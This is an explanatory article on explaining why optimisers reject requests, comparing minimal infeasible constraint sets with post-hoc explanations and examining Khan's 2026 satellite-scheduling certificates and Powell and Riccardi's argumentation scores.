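# Minimal infeasible sets as explanations of why an optimiser rejects a request, compared with explanations rebuilt afterwards

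## How an optimiser comes to reject a request, and what can count as the reason

An optimiser is a computer program that looks for the best plan that a set of rules permits. Companies use optimisers to roster staff, plan food production and sequence construction work, and satellite operators use them to decide which pictures to take on each orbit. Because hours, money and machines are limited, some requests are left out of the plan, and the people who made them want to know why. One way to explain a refusal is to add the refused request to the rules and look for a small group of rules that cannot all hold once the request is in. Another is to have a separate component examine the finished plan, rather than the rules, and work out a reason that fits it. The two kinds of explanation can look identical on a screen, but different evidence supports them, so what a person can safely do after reading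 them also differs.

The rules reach the program as mathematics. Decision variables stand for the choices that are still open, such as how many hours a machine spends on a job. Constraints are conditions that the values of the variables must meet. The objective is a number to make as large or as small as possible, such as total profit or the finishing date of a project; some problems have none, and any plan that meets the constraints will do. Together they form the constraint model. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, write the general task as

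minimise f₀(x, y) subject to fᵢ(x, y) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m,

where x collects the variables that may take any real value and y those that must be whole numbers. The whole numbers come in because so many decisions are yes-or-no, with 1 for "this student takes this course in this semester" and 0 for "she does not". They also make the task hard. Problems of this type are NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves all of them in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.

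A solver is general-purpose software that takes such a model and searches for values of the variables. Values that meet every constraint form a feasible solution, and a model with no feasible solution is infeasible. The documentation of Gurobi's *Explainer*, a tool for diagnosing models, gives a simple example in which one constraint requires a variable to be at least 100 while a bound limits it to at most 50. A feasibility check is a single call to the solver that tests only whether a given set of constraints can hold together, ignoring the objective. The definitions below need only this check from the solver. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (Ijima and Yawata, 2026) likewise treats the solver as an oracle that takes any subset of the constraints and returns "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

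A solver returns a plan but no reasons for what is missing from it, and this bothers specialists as well as customers. Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, cites a study in which Lawless and colleagues interviewed fifteen developers of optimisation models. The study calls the solver a "magical box" whose answers people rely on without being able to see how it arrived at them.

### Turning "why not?" into something a solver can answer

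For a solver, the question "Why is my job not in the plan?" has to be restated as "Is there any plan with my job in it?", which takes only one more constraint to ask. In *Why Not?*, a paper on scheduling Earth observation satellites, Khan (2026) has a variable for each imaging order that equals 1 when the order is on the schedule. To ask about a rejected order, Khan adds the constraint that its variable equals 1. Lera-Leri and colleagues do the same for a student who wants to know why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4 of a degree plan. For "why is this course in my plan at all?", they add a constraint that forbids the course, and for "why this one instead of that one?", they add both kinds. The added constraint is called the request constraint, and the constraint model together with it is called the augmented model.

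One feasibility check on the augmented model now sorts the refusals. If the augmented model is infeasible, no plan of any quality can include the request, and it is an infeasible request. If the augmented model is feasible, plans with the request in them do exist and the solver passed them over because they score worse on the objective. That is an outcompeted request. (There is also the occasional tie, where a plan with the request would have been just as good and the solver happened to land on another.)

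Suppose a machine is open for eight hours and there are three jobs of three hours each, two worth 500 and one worth 200. Only two jobs fit, so the best plan takes the two worth 500, for a total of 1,000. Forcing in the third job lowers the best possible total to 700, so that job is outcompeted. The useful explanation for its owner is that including it would lower the total by 300 and displace one of the other jobs. In such cases, Khan lists the orders that would drop out and gives the loss in mission value.

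Several methods make an outcompeted request look infeasible by adding a constraint on the plan's value, such as that it must earn at least 1,000. Assuming that each job runs once or not at all, three constraints now conflict, although any two can hold together: the cheap job runs, the machine is open for eight hours, and the plan earns at least 1,000. Lera-Leri and colleagues add a bound of this kind to the model for every question a user asks. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for answer set programming, which is a logic-based way of stating such problems, suggests nearly the same step for the question "why is this answer optimal?" It suggests requiring a strictly smaller penalty, then explaining why no answer meets that requirement. If the user's alternative ties with the plan, a bound of "at least as good" leaves the model feasible, which shows that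 the alternative was no worse and is a fair answer to a complaint, whereas "strictly better" hides the tie.

The trick lets a single technique cover both kinds of refusal, but it risks confusing them. A bound on the objective is only the level that the best plan reached, not a physical limit or a regulation, so it is wrong to tell someone that a request is impossible when granting it would cost 300.

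### Minimal infeasible sets

Now take one machine on one day and a customer with a job that needs three hours. The machine is open for eight hours. Earlier customers hold firm bookings for six of them. The job also requires a particular operator, and she is absent. If h is the number of hours the machine spends on the new job and b the number it spends on the earlier bookings, the augmented model has four constraints:

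- r, the request: h ≥ 3
- c1, the opening hours: h + b ≤ 8
- c2, the earlier bookings: b ≥ 6
- c3, the absent operator: h ≤ 0

The constraints have a solution without r (h = 0, b = 6) but none with it, so the request is infeasible. But "these four constraints conflict" is a poor explanation, and in a real model the list would contain hundreds or thousands of constraints.

An infeasible core is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. In the machine job, all four constraints form an infeasible core. So do r, c1 and c3, although c1 contributes nothing to that conflict. A minimal infeasible set is an infeasible core in which removing any one constraint lets the rest hold together. The machine job has two such sets.

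- {r, c1, c2}: three hours and six hours make nine, and the machine is open for eight.
- {r, c3}: the job needs three hours and, without the operator, can have none.

Some definitions require every proper subset to be feasible. This is equivalent to requiring that the set become feasible when any one constraint is removed, because removing further constraints can never make a feasible set infeasible. Four feasibility checks are therefore enough for {r, c1, c2}, one to confirm that the whole set is infeasible and three to confirm that removing any one member makes it feasible. Anyone who has the constraint model can run these checks, so a minimal infeasible set is a certificate, meaning an explanation that a sceptic can verify without trusting whoever produced it.

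If the model was feasible before the request was added, every minimal infeasible set of the augmented model contains the request constraint r, because any set without r is part of the original model, which has a solution. The customer therefore learns nothing from r itself, and the other members of the set are the explanation.

A minimal infeasible set can be larger than the smallest one. For the machine job, the smallest is {r, c3}, with two constraints, but {r, c1, c2} is also minimal because removing any one of its three constraints makes the rest feasible. Gurobi introduces the notion as "the smallest subset of constraints and variable bounds" that is still infeasible, and Khan, after a correct definition, describes the output of the extraction routine as the smallest set of rules that blocks the order. A reader who takes either phrase literally will believe that no shorter explanation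 exists, when the routine may have returned the longer of two. Lera-Leri and colleagues correctly note that the sets for one model can differ in size. They would prefer the smallest because short explanations are easier to follow, but finding it takes so much more computation that they accept whichever one the solver returns.

The size of a set also depends on how the model is written. In Fellahi's example, a modeller writes |x| ≤ b as one constraint, and the modelling software passes it to the solver as two, x ≤ b and x ≥ −b. Similarly, in the machine example, if c2 stood for two separate three-hour bookings, each with its own constraint, the three-member set would have four members, because it takes both bookings to leave no room for the job. Both versions are valid, so set sizes can be meaningfully compared only when they come from the same model, divided into constraints in the same way.

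The idea has several names. In mathematical programming it is called an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), or sometimes an irreducible inconsistent subsystem. In logic and constraint solving it is called a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), which *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) defines as above, but with "clause" in place of "constraint". *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007), a tutorial for readers from both fields, lists IIS, minimal conflict set, minimal unsatisfiable core and MUS as names for the same thing.

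### Where the idea comes from

Most of the early work concerned mathematics, debugging and diagnosis rather than customers' refused requests. Gleeson and Ryan (1990), in *Identifying Minimally Infeasible Subsystems of Inequalities*, showed that finding all the minimal infeasible subsystems of an infeasible system of linear inequalities amounts to finding all the corners of a related polyhedron. Chinneck and Dravnieks (1991), in *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs*, wanted to help people debug their models. Computers had become fast enough that the main difficulty with a large linear program was writing it down correctly rather than solving it, and large new models were often infeasible for no visible reason. Their filtering routines were guaranteed to find at least one minimal set, unlike earlier methods. In artificial intelligence, Reiter (1987), in *A Theory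 of Diagnosis from First Principles*, had already arrived at a closely related structure by studying broken devices. Reiter starts from a description of how a device should behave, an observation that contradicts it, and the assumption that each component works. A conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal group of components such that no longer assuming they work removes the contradiction.

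The result of Gleeson and Ryan is worth seeing at work, since it shows what kind of proof a minimal infeasible set is. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, state it for a system Ax ≤ b: the minimal infeasible sets correspond one to one with the vertices of

P = { y : yA = 0, yb = −1, y ≥ 0 }.

The entries of y are weights, one for each constraint. The condition yA = 0 means that the variables cancel when the weighted constraints are added, and yb = −1 means that the sum is the false statement 0 ≤ −1. In the machine example, the request becomes −h ≤ −3 and the bookings become −b ≤ −6, so that all four constraints point the same way. Adding r, c1 and c2 with weight 1 each gives 0 ≤ −3 + 8 − 6, which is 0 ≤ −1. Adding r and c3 with weight one third each also gives 0 ≤ −1. Here P is a line segment with these two sets of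 weights as its endpoints, so there are exactly two minimal infeasible sets. In the first sum, −1 corresponds to the one hour by which the job exceeds the free time. This method does not carry over directly to problems whose variables must be whole numbers, because such a system can be infeasible even when no weighted sum of its inequalities is contradictory.

### What would have to give way

A customer who learns why the job was refused will usually then ask what would get it accepted. A correction set is a set of constraints whose removal makes the augmented model feasible, and it is minimal if removing only part of it would not be enough. Dropping r is always a correction, but it only means withdrawing the request. If r stays, the machine job has two minimal correction sets, {c1, c3} and {c2, c3}. In both cases the operator has to be back, and the shop must also either open longer or release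 some booked time.

Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, classify the two as different kinds of explanation. A minimal inconsistent set is attributive, meaning that it traces an outcome to the parts of the model responsible for it. A set of constraints to relax is actionable, because it identifies a change that would produce the desired outcome. In their example of rerouting traffic in a telecommunications network, some constraints must always hold and only the others can be relaxed. In the machine example, if nothing can bring the operator in today, c3 is fixed and no correction set keeps the request, so longer opening hours would not help.

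Correction sets and minimal infeasible sets determine each other. Every correction set shares at least one constraint with every minimal infeasible set, because otherwise a whole infeasible set would remain after the removal and the model would still be infeasible. Conversely, any set that shares a constraint with every minimal infeasible set is a correction set, because removing it breaks all the minimal infeasible sets, and every infeasible collection of constraints contains one. A set that shares a member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set of that collection. Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, state that the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal infeasible sets, and that the minimal infeasible sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction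 sets.

The machine example is small enough to check by hand. If r can be removed like everything else, the minimal correction sets are {r}, {c1, c3} and {c2, c3}. A set that shares an element with each of these must contain r, plus either c3, which is in both remaining sets, or both c1 and c2. The minimal sets that do this are {r, c3} and {r, c1, c2}, which are the two minimal infeasible sets again.

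Reiter proved the relation for diagnoses and conflicts, and illustrated it with a binary adder built from five logic gates. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the circuit gets both of its outputs wrong. There are two minimal conflicts, {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}. Gate X1 belongs to both, so a fault in X1 alone would explain both wrong outputs. Otherwise X2 must be faulty together with A2 or O1. Reiter's algorithm for computing all the diagnoses could miss some, and Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson published a corrected version with a proof. The error was in the search procedure and does not affect the relation.

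Relaxing a constraint in a minimal infeasible set can resolve that conflict, but the optimiser will accept the request only if no other such set remains. Suppose the customer receives {r, c1, c2} as the reason and persuades the shop to stay open for nine hours. The three and six hours now fit, but the optimiser still refuses the job because the operator is absent. The explanation was correct, since the constraints it cited did rule out the job, but there was also a second proof of the refusal that did not involve opening hours. The shorter explanation would have been no more helpful, because if the operator came back and the shop kept its original hours, the job would still be an hour too long.

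A minimal infeasible set does not show whether it is the only one. People who debug models have long known this and work in rounds. Chinneck describes a cycle of isolating a set, repairing it, and starting again if the model is still infeasible. This works for an engineer, but less well for a customer who has already paid for the extra hour. Listing every set in advance would prevent the surprise, but Amaldi and colleagues point out that the number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the system. It takes less computation to test the proposed change before anyone acts on it, by relaxing the constraint in the model and running one more feasibility check. For the ninth hour, that check would have shown that the model was still infeasible.

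When minimal infeasible sets overlap, removing one shared constraint can repair them all. Chinneck gives an example with the sets {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}, where removing either A or D makes the problem feasible. Removing B and C together also works, and that correction set is minimal but not the smallest. The two sets for the machine job share only the request, so granting it requires two separate changes.

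A correction set also doesn't specify how far a constraint has to move. Removing c1 would mean the machine never closes, but one extra hour is enough. These amounts have to be computed separately, so Gurobi has one routine for diagnosing a conflict and another for restoring feasibility, which reports how much each limit has to move.

### Reasons read off the finished plan

A post-hoc layer explains a decision from the finished output, without reasoning over the solver's constraints. It may draw on a knowledge graph, a set of rules or a language model. Khan classes all existing explanation systems for satellite scheduling as post-hoc layers. Such layers are practical because they work with any optimiser, including one whose model only the vendor has seen.

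Such a layer might be given the machine's calendar for an eight-hour day with six hours filled. The job needs three hours and only two are free, so the layer reports that the machine is too full. This happens to be correct, and it matches {r, c1, c2}, but it leaves out the operator, whose absence is not on the calendar. A routine that extracts a minimal infeasible set may also return {r, c1, c2} and leave out the operator, so the omission alone does not distinguish the two approaches. They differ when the customer offers to pay for a ninth hour. One feasibility check on the constraint model shows that the job would still fail, because the operator is absent. A layer that has only the calendar would find that the job now fits, and would have no information to correct that answer.

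The calendar also doesn't show whether the six filled hours are firm commitments or jobs that the optimiser chose because they paid better. If they are firm commitments, the new job is infeasible as long as the day has eight hours. Otherwise it is outcompeted, and a higher offer might get it in, at least if the operator is present. "The machine is too full" fits both cases, so the customer can't tell from it which one applies.

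The problem is worse if the bookings come to only five hours. The job then fits in the three free hours, and the only obstacle is the operator. A layer that has to produce an answer may cite a plausible reason instead, such as low priority or a gap in an awkward part of the day. Khan calls this kind of error non-causal attribution, which means citing a believable factor that did not decide the outcome. Khan's evaluation tests explanations for soundness (the cited constraints are in the model and do rule the request out), completeness (no necessary constraint is missing) and stability (the same question gets the same explanation when the solver runs again).

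The name "post-hoc" can mislead, because a minimal infeasible set also comes after the event, once the plan exists and somebody has complained about it. The distinction depends on whether the explanation is derived from the constraints. Fellahi's software library starts from a model that has already been solved, but it is not post-hoc in this sense because it works on the model itself. It reports a quantity only when both the model's structure and the solver can justify it, and otherwise marks the quantity as unavailable.

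Even when we have access to the model, not every fact about it explains why a request was rejected. One common report on a solved model lists the binding constraints, which the plan meets with nothing to spare, and gives the slack in the others. In the machine's plan, h = 0 and b = 6, the opening hours (c1) have two hours of slack. This makes c1 look irrelevant, although it belongs to one of the two minimal infeasible sets. The report gives the slack in the shop's existing plan, but the customer is asking about a plan that includes the job, for which the opening hours are an hour too short.

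## Rejected satellite imaging orders: certificates taken from the scheduler's model

The machine job had four constraints, few enough to check by hand. A scheduler for imaging satellites has more than a hundred even in a small test, and the constraint that blocks an image may concern a ground station thousands of kilometres from the place being photographed. In March 2026 Najeeb Khan, founder of the Canadian start-up Serana AI, published a method that takes the reasons for each refusal from the scheduler's own constraint model.

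An order asks for a picture of one place on the ground. A satellite can take the picture only during an imaging pass, the short period when its orbit brings the place into view. It then holds the data in memory until a downlink pass, when it flies over a ground station and can send them down. Khan's model plans both kinds of pass together, so an order can fail even when a satellite has a perfect view of the target.

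### The scheduling model

Let y(a) equal 1 if order a is on the schedule, and let x(a, p) equal 1 if a satellite takes the picture for order a on imaging pass p. Both equal 0 otherwise. Four rules, simplified here, govern the schedule.

- Assignment: Σₚ x(a, p) = y(a). An order on the schedule uses exactly one pass, and any other order uses none.
- Downlink: x(a, p) ≤ Σ z(a, d), where z(a, d) equals 1 if the satellite sends the picture down on downlink pass d. The sum covers only the same satellite's downlink passes after p.
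- Overlap: x(a, p) + x(b, q) ≤ 1 if p and q are passes of one satellite that overlap, or that leave it too little time to turn from one target to the other.
- Storage: L + M(t) − S(t) ≤ C at every time t. Here L is the data on board at the start, M(t) the volume of pictures taken by time t, S(t) the volume sent down by then, and C the satellite's capacity.

The solver looks for the schedule with the highest total mission value among those that obey these rules. If a satellite has no downlink pass after p, the sum in the downlink rule is empty, so the rule becomes x(a, p) ≤ 0. This has the same form as the absent operator's constraint, h ≤ 0.

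Operators do not want to read algebra, so Khan tags every constraint with a category they already use, such as NO_DOWNLINK or STORAGE_UPPER_BOUND. Several constraints can share a tag, because each satellite has its own storage limit. The solver ignores the tags when it checks feasibility, so it cannot detect a wrong one. If a programmer labelled an overlap rule as a storage limit, the certificate would still be a valid proof, but the operator would read the wrong reason for the rejection.

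### Ten orders and one ground station

Khan's main test uses three commercial radar satellites with real orbital data, ten orders and a twelve-hour period. Two of the satellites, S1 and S2, have orbits inclined at 53 degrees, so they never come near the poles, but the third, S3, does. Khan allows only one ground station, on Svalbard in the high Arctic, which gives S3 four downlink passes and S1 and S2 none. Each satellite starts with 80% of its 8 GB memory full, which leaves 1.6 GB, less than the 1.8 GB that every picture needs.

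The resulting model has 34 imaging passes, four downlink passes and 110 tagged constraints. Its best schedule includes one of the ten orders. Two others are outcompeted requests, which lost their places to orders of higher priority, and the remaining seven are infeasible. Khan built the case so that different rules would block the same order on different satellites, which makes it a demanding test of an explanation. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how often such refusals occur in practice, and few operators would run a fleet like this.

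### Extracting a minimal set by deletion

For each infeasible order, Khan's routine starts from the augmented model and tests the constraints one at a time. It removes a constraint and checks whether the rest are feasible. If they are still infeasible, the removed constraint isn't needed for the conflict, and the routine leaves it out permanently. If they are feasible, the routine puts the constraint back. The constraints that remain at the end form a minimal infeasible set. Chinneck calls this procedure the deletion filter.

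A constraint kept early on remains necessary after later deletions. The routine kept it because the other constraints then present were feasible without it. Later deletions only shrink that group, and a feasible group stays feasible when constraints are removed, so removing the kept constraint at the end would still make the rest feasible.

Three of the seven infeasible orders had possible passes on both types of satellite. Consider a simplified order of this kind, with one pass on S1 and one on S3. The request constraint puts the order on the schedule, and the assignment rule then requires one of the two passes. Suppose the routine holds both of these fixed and tests three others:

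- m1: the picture must fit in S1's memory, which is too full
- d1: S1 must have a downlink pass after taking the picture, and it has none
- m3: the picture must fit in S3's memory, which is too full at the time of its pass

With m1 removed, S1 still cannot send the picture down and S3 still has no room for it, so the set remains infeasible and the routine leaves m1 out. Removing d1 as well would let S1 take the picture, so the routine puts d1 back. Removing m3 would let S3 take it, so the routine puts m3 back too. It returns d1 and m3, which in the operator's categories are a missing downlink and a full memory. Khan's certificates report the same pair for all three orders.

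The request and the assignment rule are as necessary to this conflict as d1 and m3. If an order could be scheduled without using a pass, a shortage of memory would not block it. Yet Khan's seven certificates seem to omit both the request and the rule. They cite 15 constraints in all. Three certificates name two kinds of obstacle, so each must cite at least two constraints, and the other four must cite at least one each, for a minimum of ten. If every certificate also cited the request or the assignment rule, the total would be at least 17.

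So the sets are minimal only when part of the model is taken as given. This is common and sensible, since operators already know that taking a picture requires a pass. CPMpy, a Python library for constraint problems, has separate inputs for "hard" constraints, which always stay in, and "soft" ones, which the routine may remove. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* recommends a similar division between what a planner can change and what is fixed for the day. In its example, a factory can make ten units of a product and two customers want eight and five. With the production limit held fixed, the planner sees only the two customers' demands as the explanation. According to the same page, a set found this way is irreducible only with respect to the constraints that the routine could drop. An operator who sees a set of two or three constraints is therefore seeing only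 part of a longer proof.

### How many checks it takes

A single run of the deletion filter needs one feasibility check for each constraint it may remove. Chinneck's example has seven constraints, three of which conflict, and takes seven checks. Khan gives a looser figure, in which the number of checks grows with k × c, where k is the size of the final set and c is the number of candidate constraints.

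That product better describes the additive method, another procedure in Chinneck's tutorial. This method starts with no constraints and adds them until the set becomes infeasible. The last constraint added must belong to a conflict, so the method keeps it and starts adding again from the constraints kept so far, finding one member of the conflict in each round. It takes fifteen checks on the same seven constraints, counting the checks on the members found so far. It can be much faster than deletion when the conflict is small and its members come early in the list. Chinneck also describes a method that combines the two, adding constraints until the set becomes infeasible and then applying the deletion filter only to the constraints added.

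Routines can make fewer checks by using more of what the solver returns. When CP-SAT, the Google solver that Khan uses, finds a set infeasible, it can also return an infeasible core, and CPMpy's routine starts from that core instead of the full list. Each time a later check finds infeasibility, the routine moves to the new core, which may discard many constraints at once. The drawback is that the core depends on how the solver searched, whereas a plain deletion filter uses only the solver's answer on whether the set is feasible.

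### Orders that lost to better ones

The two outcompeted orders don't need the deletion step, because there is no conflict to find. The method forces each order into the schedule, solves again, and compares the new schedule with the original to find the lost mission value and the displaced orders.

The loss is the more dependable part of this answer. If the solver proves both schedules optimal, the difference between their values is the same on every run, but the list of displaced orders may change. If either of two equally valuable orders could give up the slot the new order needs, the solver may name one of them on one run and the other on the next, and the customer who would lose out might reasonably ask why. Khan's scores cover only the seven infeasible orders, so they do not show how stable these comparisons are.

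Operators can also ask for the cheapest change that would get an order accepted. Khan's examples are raising the cloud-cover limit on one pass from 20% to 28% or adding a twelve-minute downlink slot at a particular station. The tests did not include the full version of this query, which weighs operational costs.

### What the properties mean and how the certificates scored

Khan calls an explanation sound if every tag it cites corresponds to a constraint in the model, the cited constraints are together sufficient to rule the order out, and each of them is necessary for that. The last condition is minimality, as defined earlier. All 15 cited constraints met these conditions, but sufficiency is a property of a whole certificate, so that condition has seven results rather than 15.

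As Khan acknowledges, the algorithm guarantees soundness if the deletion filter and the solver are both correct. The score of 15 out of 15 is therefore evidence that the code has no bug on these orders, rather than a measure of the method's accuracy. The certificates were short, with an average of 2.1 constraints, a median of 2 and a maximum of 3. Khan considers this well within what an operator can keep in mind, but no operators took part, and Khan calls for user studies.

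Khan's completeness covers only the constraints needed for the proof, so it is much weaker than the everyday meaning of the word. In the simplified order, d1 and m3 are complete because together they block both passes, even though S1's full memory is another obstacle and is not in the certificate. A customer may well take "complete explanation" to mean a list of everything blocking the order, which the method does not provide. Completeness here is the same condition as sufficiency, which the soundness check already covers.

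Readers can also infer too much from necessity. Like the ninth hour at the machine shop, a downlink pass for S1 would resolve the cited conflict, but the simplified order would still be rejected because m1 would still rule S1 out. More memory on S3 would get the order accepted, since S3 already has a way to send its data down. Khan writes that removing either of the two cited obstacles makes these orders schedulable on the other type of satellite. This is true of the cited set by definition, but checking it for the whole model requires a separate feasibility test. By Khan's figures, all three satellites start with too little memory for even one picture, so a second obstacle on S1 is a real possibility.

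The counterfactual test comes closer to what an operator cares about. For each certificate, Khan copied the problem and repaired the kinds of constraint that the certificate cited. He added memory if it cited storage, and a made-up downlink pass if it cited a missing downlink. All seven orders then became schedulable. The deletion filter does not guarantee this, because a second conflict could have survived the repairs.

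This is weaker evidence than it looks, however. When a certificate cited both kinds of obstacle, the test repaired both, so it does not show whether either repair alone would have been enough. The repairs can also affect more than the constraints cited. Extra memory can remove several storage limits at once, and a new downlink pass can free memory as well as provide a way to send the picture. For the simplified order, the combined repair might fix m1 by accident. Making one repair at a time would have tested whether each was enough by itself, which matters to someone with the budget for only one.

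To test stability, Khan ran the instance with eight random seeds, the numbers that determine a solver's arbitrary choices during its search. Khan then compared the explanations from all 28 pairs of runs using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either. Every pair scored 1.0, so all eight runs gave identical explanations.

This was also inevitable, because whether a set of constraints can all be satisfied is a mathematical fact, and a different seed changes only how the solver reaches the answer. If the filter tests the same constraints in the same order and every check runs to the end, it must return the same set. The result is still useful to an operator whose solver produces a different schedule each morning. An infeasible order cannot fit into any schedule, so its certificate does not depend on which one the solver picked. But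 changing the seed does not affect the main source of instability.

### The sequence of the tests decides the answer

Suppose the filter tests d1 before m1. Without d1, S1 still has no room for the picture, so the set remains infeasible and the filter leaves d1 out. Removing either m1 or m3 then makes a pass usable, so the filter puts both back. The certificate now consists of m1 and m3, which both carry the storage tag, so the operator reads that the satellites are full but nothing about a missing downlink. The model and the imaging order are the same as before, and both certificates are sound, minimal and complete.

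Chinneck gives the general rule that the filter returns the conflict whose first member comes latest in the list of constraints to test. If m1 is first in the list, the first step eliminates every conflict that contains m1, provided that a conflict without m1 remains. MindOpt's *Irreducible Inconsistent Subsystem (IIS)*, a page from another solver's manual, also warns that rearranging the constraints may produce a different set. A programmer can rearrange them without noticing, for instance by sorting the satellites by name or loading the orders from a new database. CPMpy's routine orders them deliberately, trying first to remove the constraints with the most variables, which tends to leave simpler ones in the explanation.

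A better test of stability would shuffle the constraints and keep the seed fixed. If the certificates changed, the operator would learn that the order had more than one obstacle. Keeping the constraints in a fixed sequence is enough to meet Khan's definition of stability, but customers may expect more. Two customers with equivalent orders could receive different reasons because one order came earlier in the file.

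The sequence also affects the size of the certificate. Fischetti (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, notes that a deletion filter stops at the first irreducible set it finds, whatever its size. Gurobi's routine tends to return small sets, and CPMpy has a separate function for finding the smallest. Khan's operators would gain little from that function, because their certificates have at most three constraints, but on a larger model the first set found could have many more constraints than the smallest.

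### When the solver cannot decide

The proof that the deletion filter works assumes every check ends in a definite answer. Solvers for problems with yes-or-no variables may run out of time first, and CP-SAT then reports the status as unknown. The filter must still either keep or drop the constraint it was testing.

If a feasibility check stops before reaching an answer, it is safe to keep the constraint being tested. The remaining set is still infeasible, though it may include a constraint it does not need. Chinneck recommends this and labels such constraints "dubious" to show that the set may not be minimal. Dropping the constraint could leave a feasible set, which would not rule out the order, so the certificate would be false. CPMpy's routine puts a constraint back only if the solver finds a solution and treats every other outcome as infeasibility, which is sound only if every check runs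 to completion. The checks on Khan's ten orders take milliseconds, so the problem is unlikely to arise there. It matters more for larger models, where an operator is most likely to set a time limit.

### Run times

On an Apple M4, a desktop-class processor, the solver found the schedule for the ten orders in 6 milliseconds. Extracting the seven certificates took 440 milliseconds, or about 63 each. Checking their soundness took another 64 milliseconds and the counterfactual tests about 1.2 seconds, but Khan treats both as development-stage work that the operator does not have to wait for.

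Khan then generated larger artificial problems, all with five ground stations, to see how the times grow. These runs measured only speed, so the correctness results still come from the single small instance.

| Orders | Satellites | Average time per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 0.176 seconds |
| 200 | 10 | 11.3 seconds |
| 50 | 5 | 0.508 seconds |
| 50 | 30 | 4.1 seconds |

With ten satellites, the time to extract each certificate grew roughly with the square of the number of orders, so eight times as many orders took about 64 times as long. A larger model has more constraints to test, and each test takes longer. Explaining every infeasible order in the batch of 200 took 14 minutes, while computing the schedule never took more than 0.21 seconds.

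Adding satellites reduced the number of certificates needed but made each one slower to compute. With 50 orders and five satellites, the solver could schedule only seven orders, and 30 needed certificates. With 30 satellites, it scheduled 31 orders, and only seven needed certificates. Each certificate took about eight times as long, at 4.1 seconds, but because there were fewer of them, the total stayed under 29 seconds. Khan's summary gives a time of under 15 seconds for typical batches of 25 to 50 orders, which fits the runs with ten satellites but not the one with 30.

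The 14 minutes would matter to an operator who wanted a reason attached to every refusal as soon as the schedule was ready, though several processors could share the work because each certificate is independent of the others. If the operator explains refusals only when a customer complains, the wait is the 11 seconds for one order, which is short enough for a support desk.

### Orders that never reach the solver

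Before orders reach the solver, Khan's system filters out those that no satellite can view and those with too much forecast cloud. The deletion filter never runs on these orders, so the reason for rejecting them comes from the first filter's record and is not backed by a minimal infeasible set. That reason may be simple and correct, but the tests of soundness and stability do not apply to it. The main test used radar satellites, which can image through cloud, so it could not have exercised the cloud rule.

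Filtering can also affect the certificates of orders that reach the solver. Suppose an order has two possible passes, one under heavy cloud and the other on a satellite with no memory left. If the filter removes the cloudy pass before the solver runs, the certificate will include only the memory limit. The certificate is sound for the model the solver received, but the customer, who might have accepted a partly cloudy picture, is never told that this was an option. The modeller would have to leave the cloudy pass in and write the cloud limit as a constraint that the routine can remove for the limit to appear in the certificate.

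Nobody has yet tested certificates of this kind on a shared set of scheduling problems. *EOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for scheduling Earth observation satellites, already records the access windows, conflicts and resource limits that such a test would need. The paper suggests that future releases could score the reported reasons for faithfulness and for consistency across similar scenarios. The consistency score would go beyond Khan's measure, which compares repeated runs on the same problem.

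Serana AI has meanwhile applied the method to communications satellites, where a typical question is whether a beam can serve another customer once rain has weakened the signal. In Satcoms Innovation Group's *Meet the Member Series* (July 2026), the company describes a planning platform for these satellites. It says that "every recommendation arrives with a verifiable explanation" and that it has filed a provisional patent on the approach. The claim about explanations goes beyond Khan's paper, which tested seven refusals in one imaging schedule. When the piece was published, the company's first project with an operator was moving from a demonstration towards a working deployment.

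## Rejected satellite imaging orders: explanations rebuilt from the finished schedule

Khan also ran a post-hoc layer on the same ten orders, as a stand-in for other researchers' explanation systems for satellite schedules. Most of the systems Khan cites come from Cheyenne Powell and Annalisa Riccardi of the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, whose work the European Space Agency helped to fund. A Strathclyde doctoral thesis, *Explainable AI in satellite scheduling* (2026), combines their three techniques: argumentation, databases that operators can question in plain English, and text from language models. The explanations are meant to be model-agnostic, meaning that they work with any scheduler.

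### Points for and against an action

In *Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation*, Powell and Riccardi (2024) aim to explain why a satellite takes one action rather than another at a given moment. The satellite can photograph one of ten targets, process a picture, send one to the ground or do nothing. The schedule comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

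The explanation layer adds up points for each possible action. A condition that holds, such as a ground station within reach, usually adds 1. A missing ground station subtracts 5, which is meant to cancel any points in the action's favour. The layer also adds the probability the scheduler gave the action, and subtracts points for rival actions using the same probabilities. The table shows the rounded points for sending down two pictures at second 208, leaving out terms close to zero.

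| | Picture of target 4 (chosen) | Picture of target 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mission goal | 1 | 1 |
| Processed picture in memory | 1 | 1 |
| Ground station within reach | 1 | 1 |
| Scheduler's own probability | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Rival downlinks | −0.03 | −0.97 |
| Rival processing actions | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Total | 4.01 | 2.12 |

The two columns differ only in the scheduler's own probability and in the rival downlinks, and both come from the scheduler's preferences. Everything an operator could look up independently is the same for both pictures. The totals therefore show that the scheduler preferred target 4, which the operator already knew, but they don't show why. Powell and Riccardi conclude that the choice was justifiable, but the same calculation would have justified target 7 if the scheduler had preferred it.

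The totals also don't show whether an action is impossible or just unattractive. At the same moment, processing a picture of target 10 scores 0.40, although the satellite has no such picture in memory and the paper's rules make the action impossible. The missing picture lowers the score by only 1 point. In another example, photographing a target that the satellite cannot see scores 1.49. The published table subtracts 1 point for this, but the paper's formula subtracts 5, which would give a total of −2.51.

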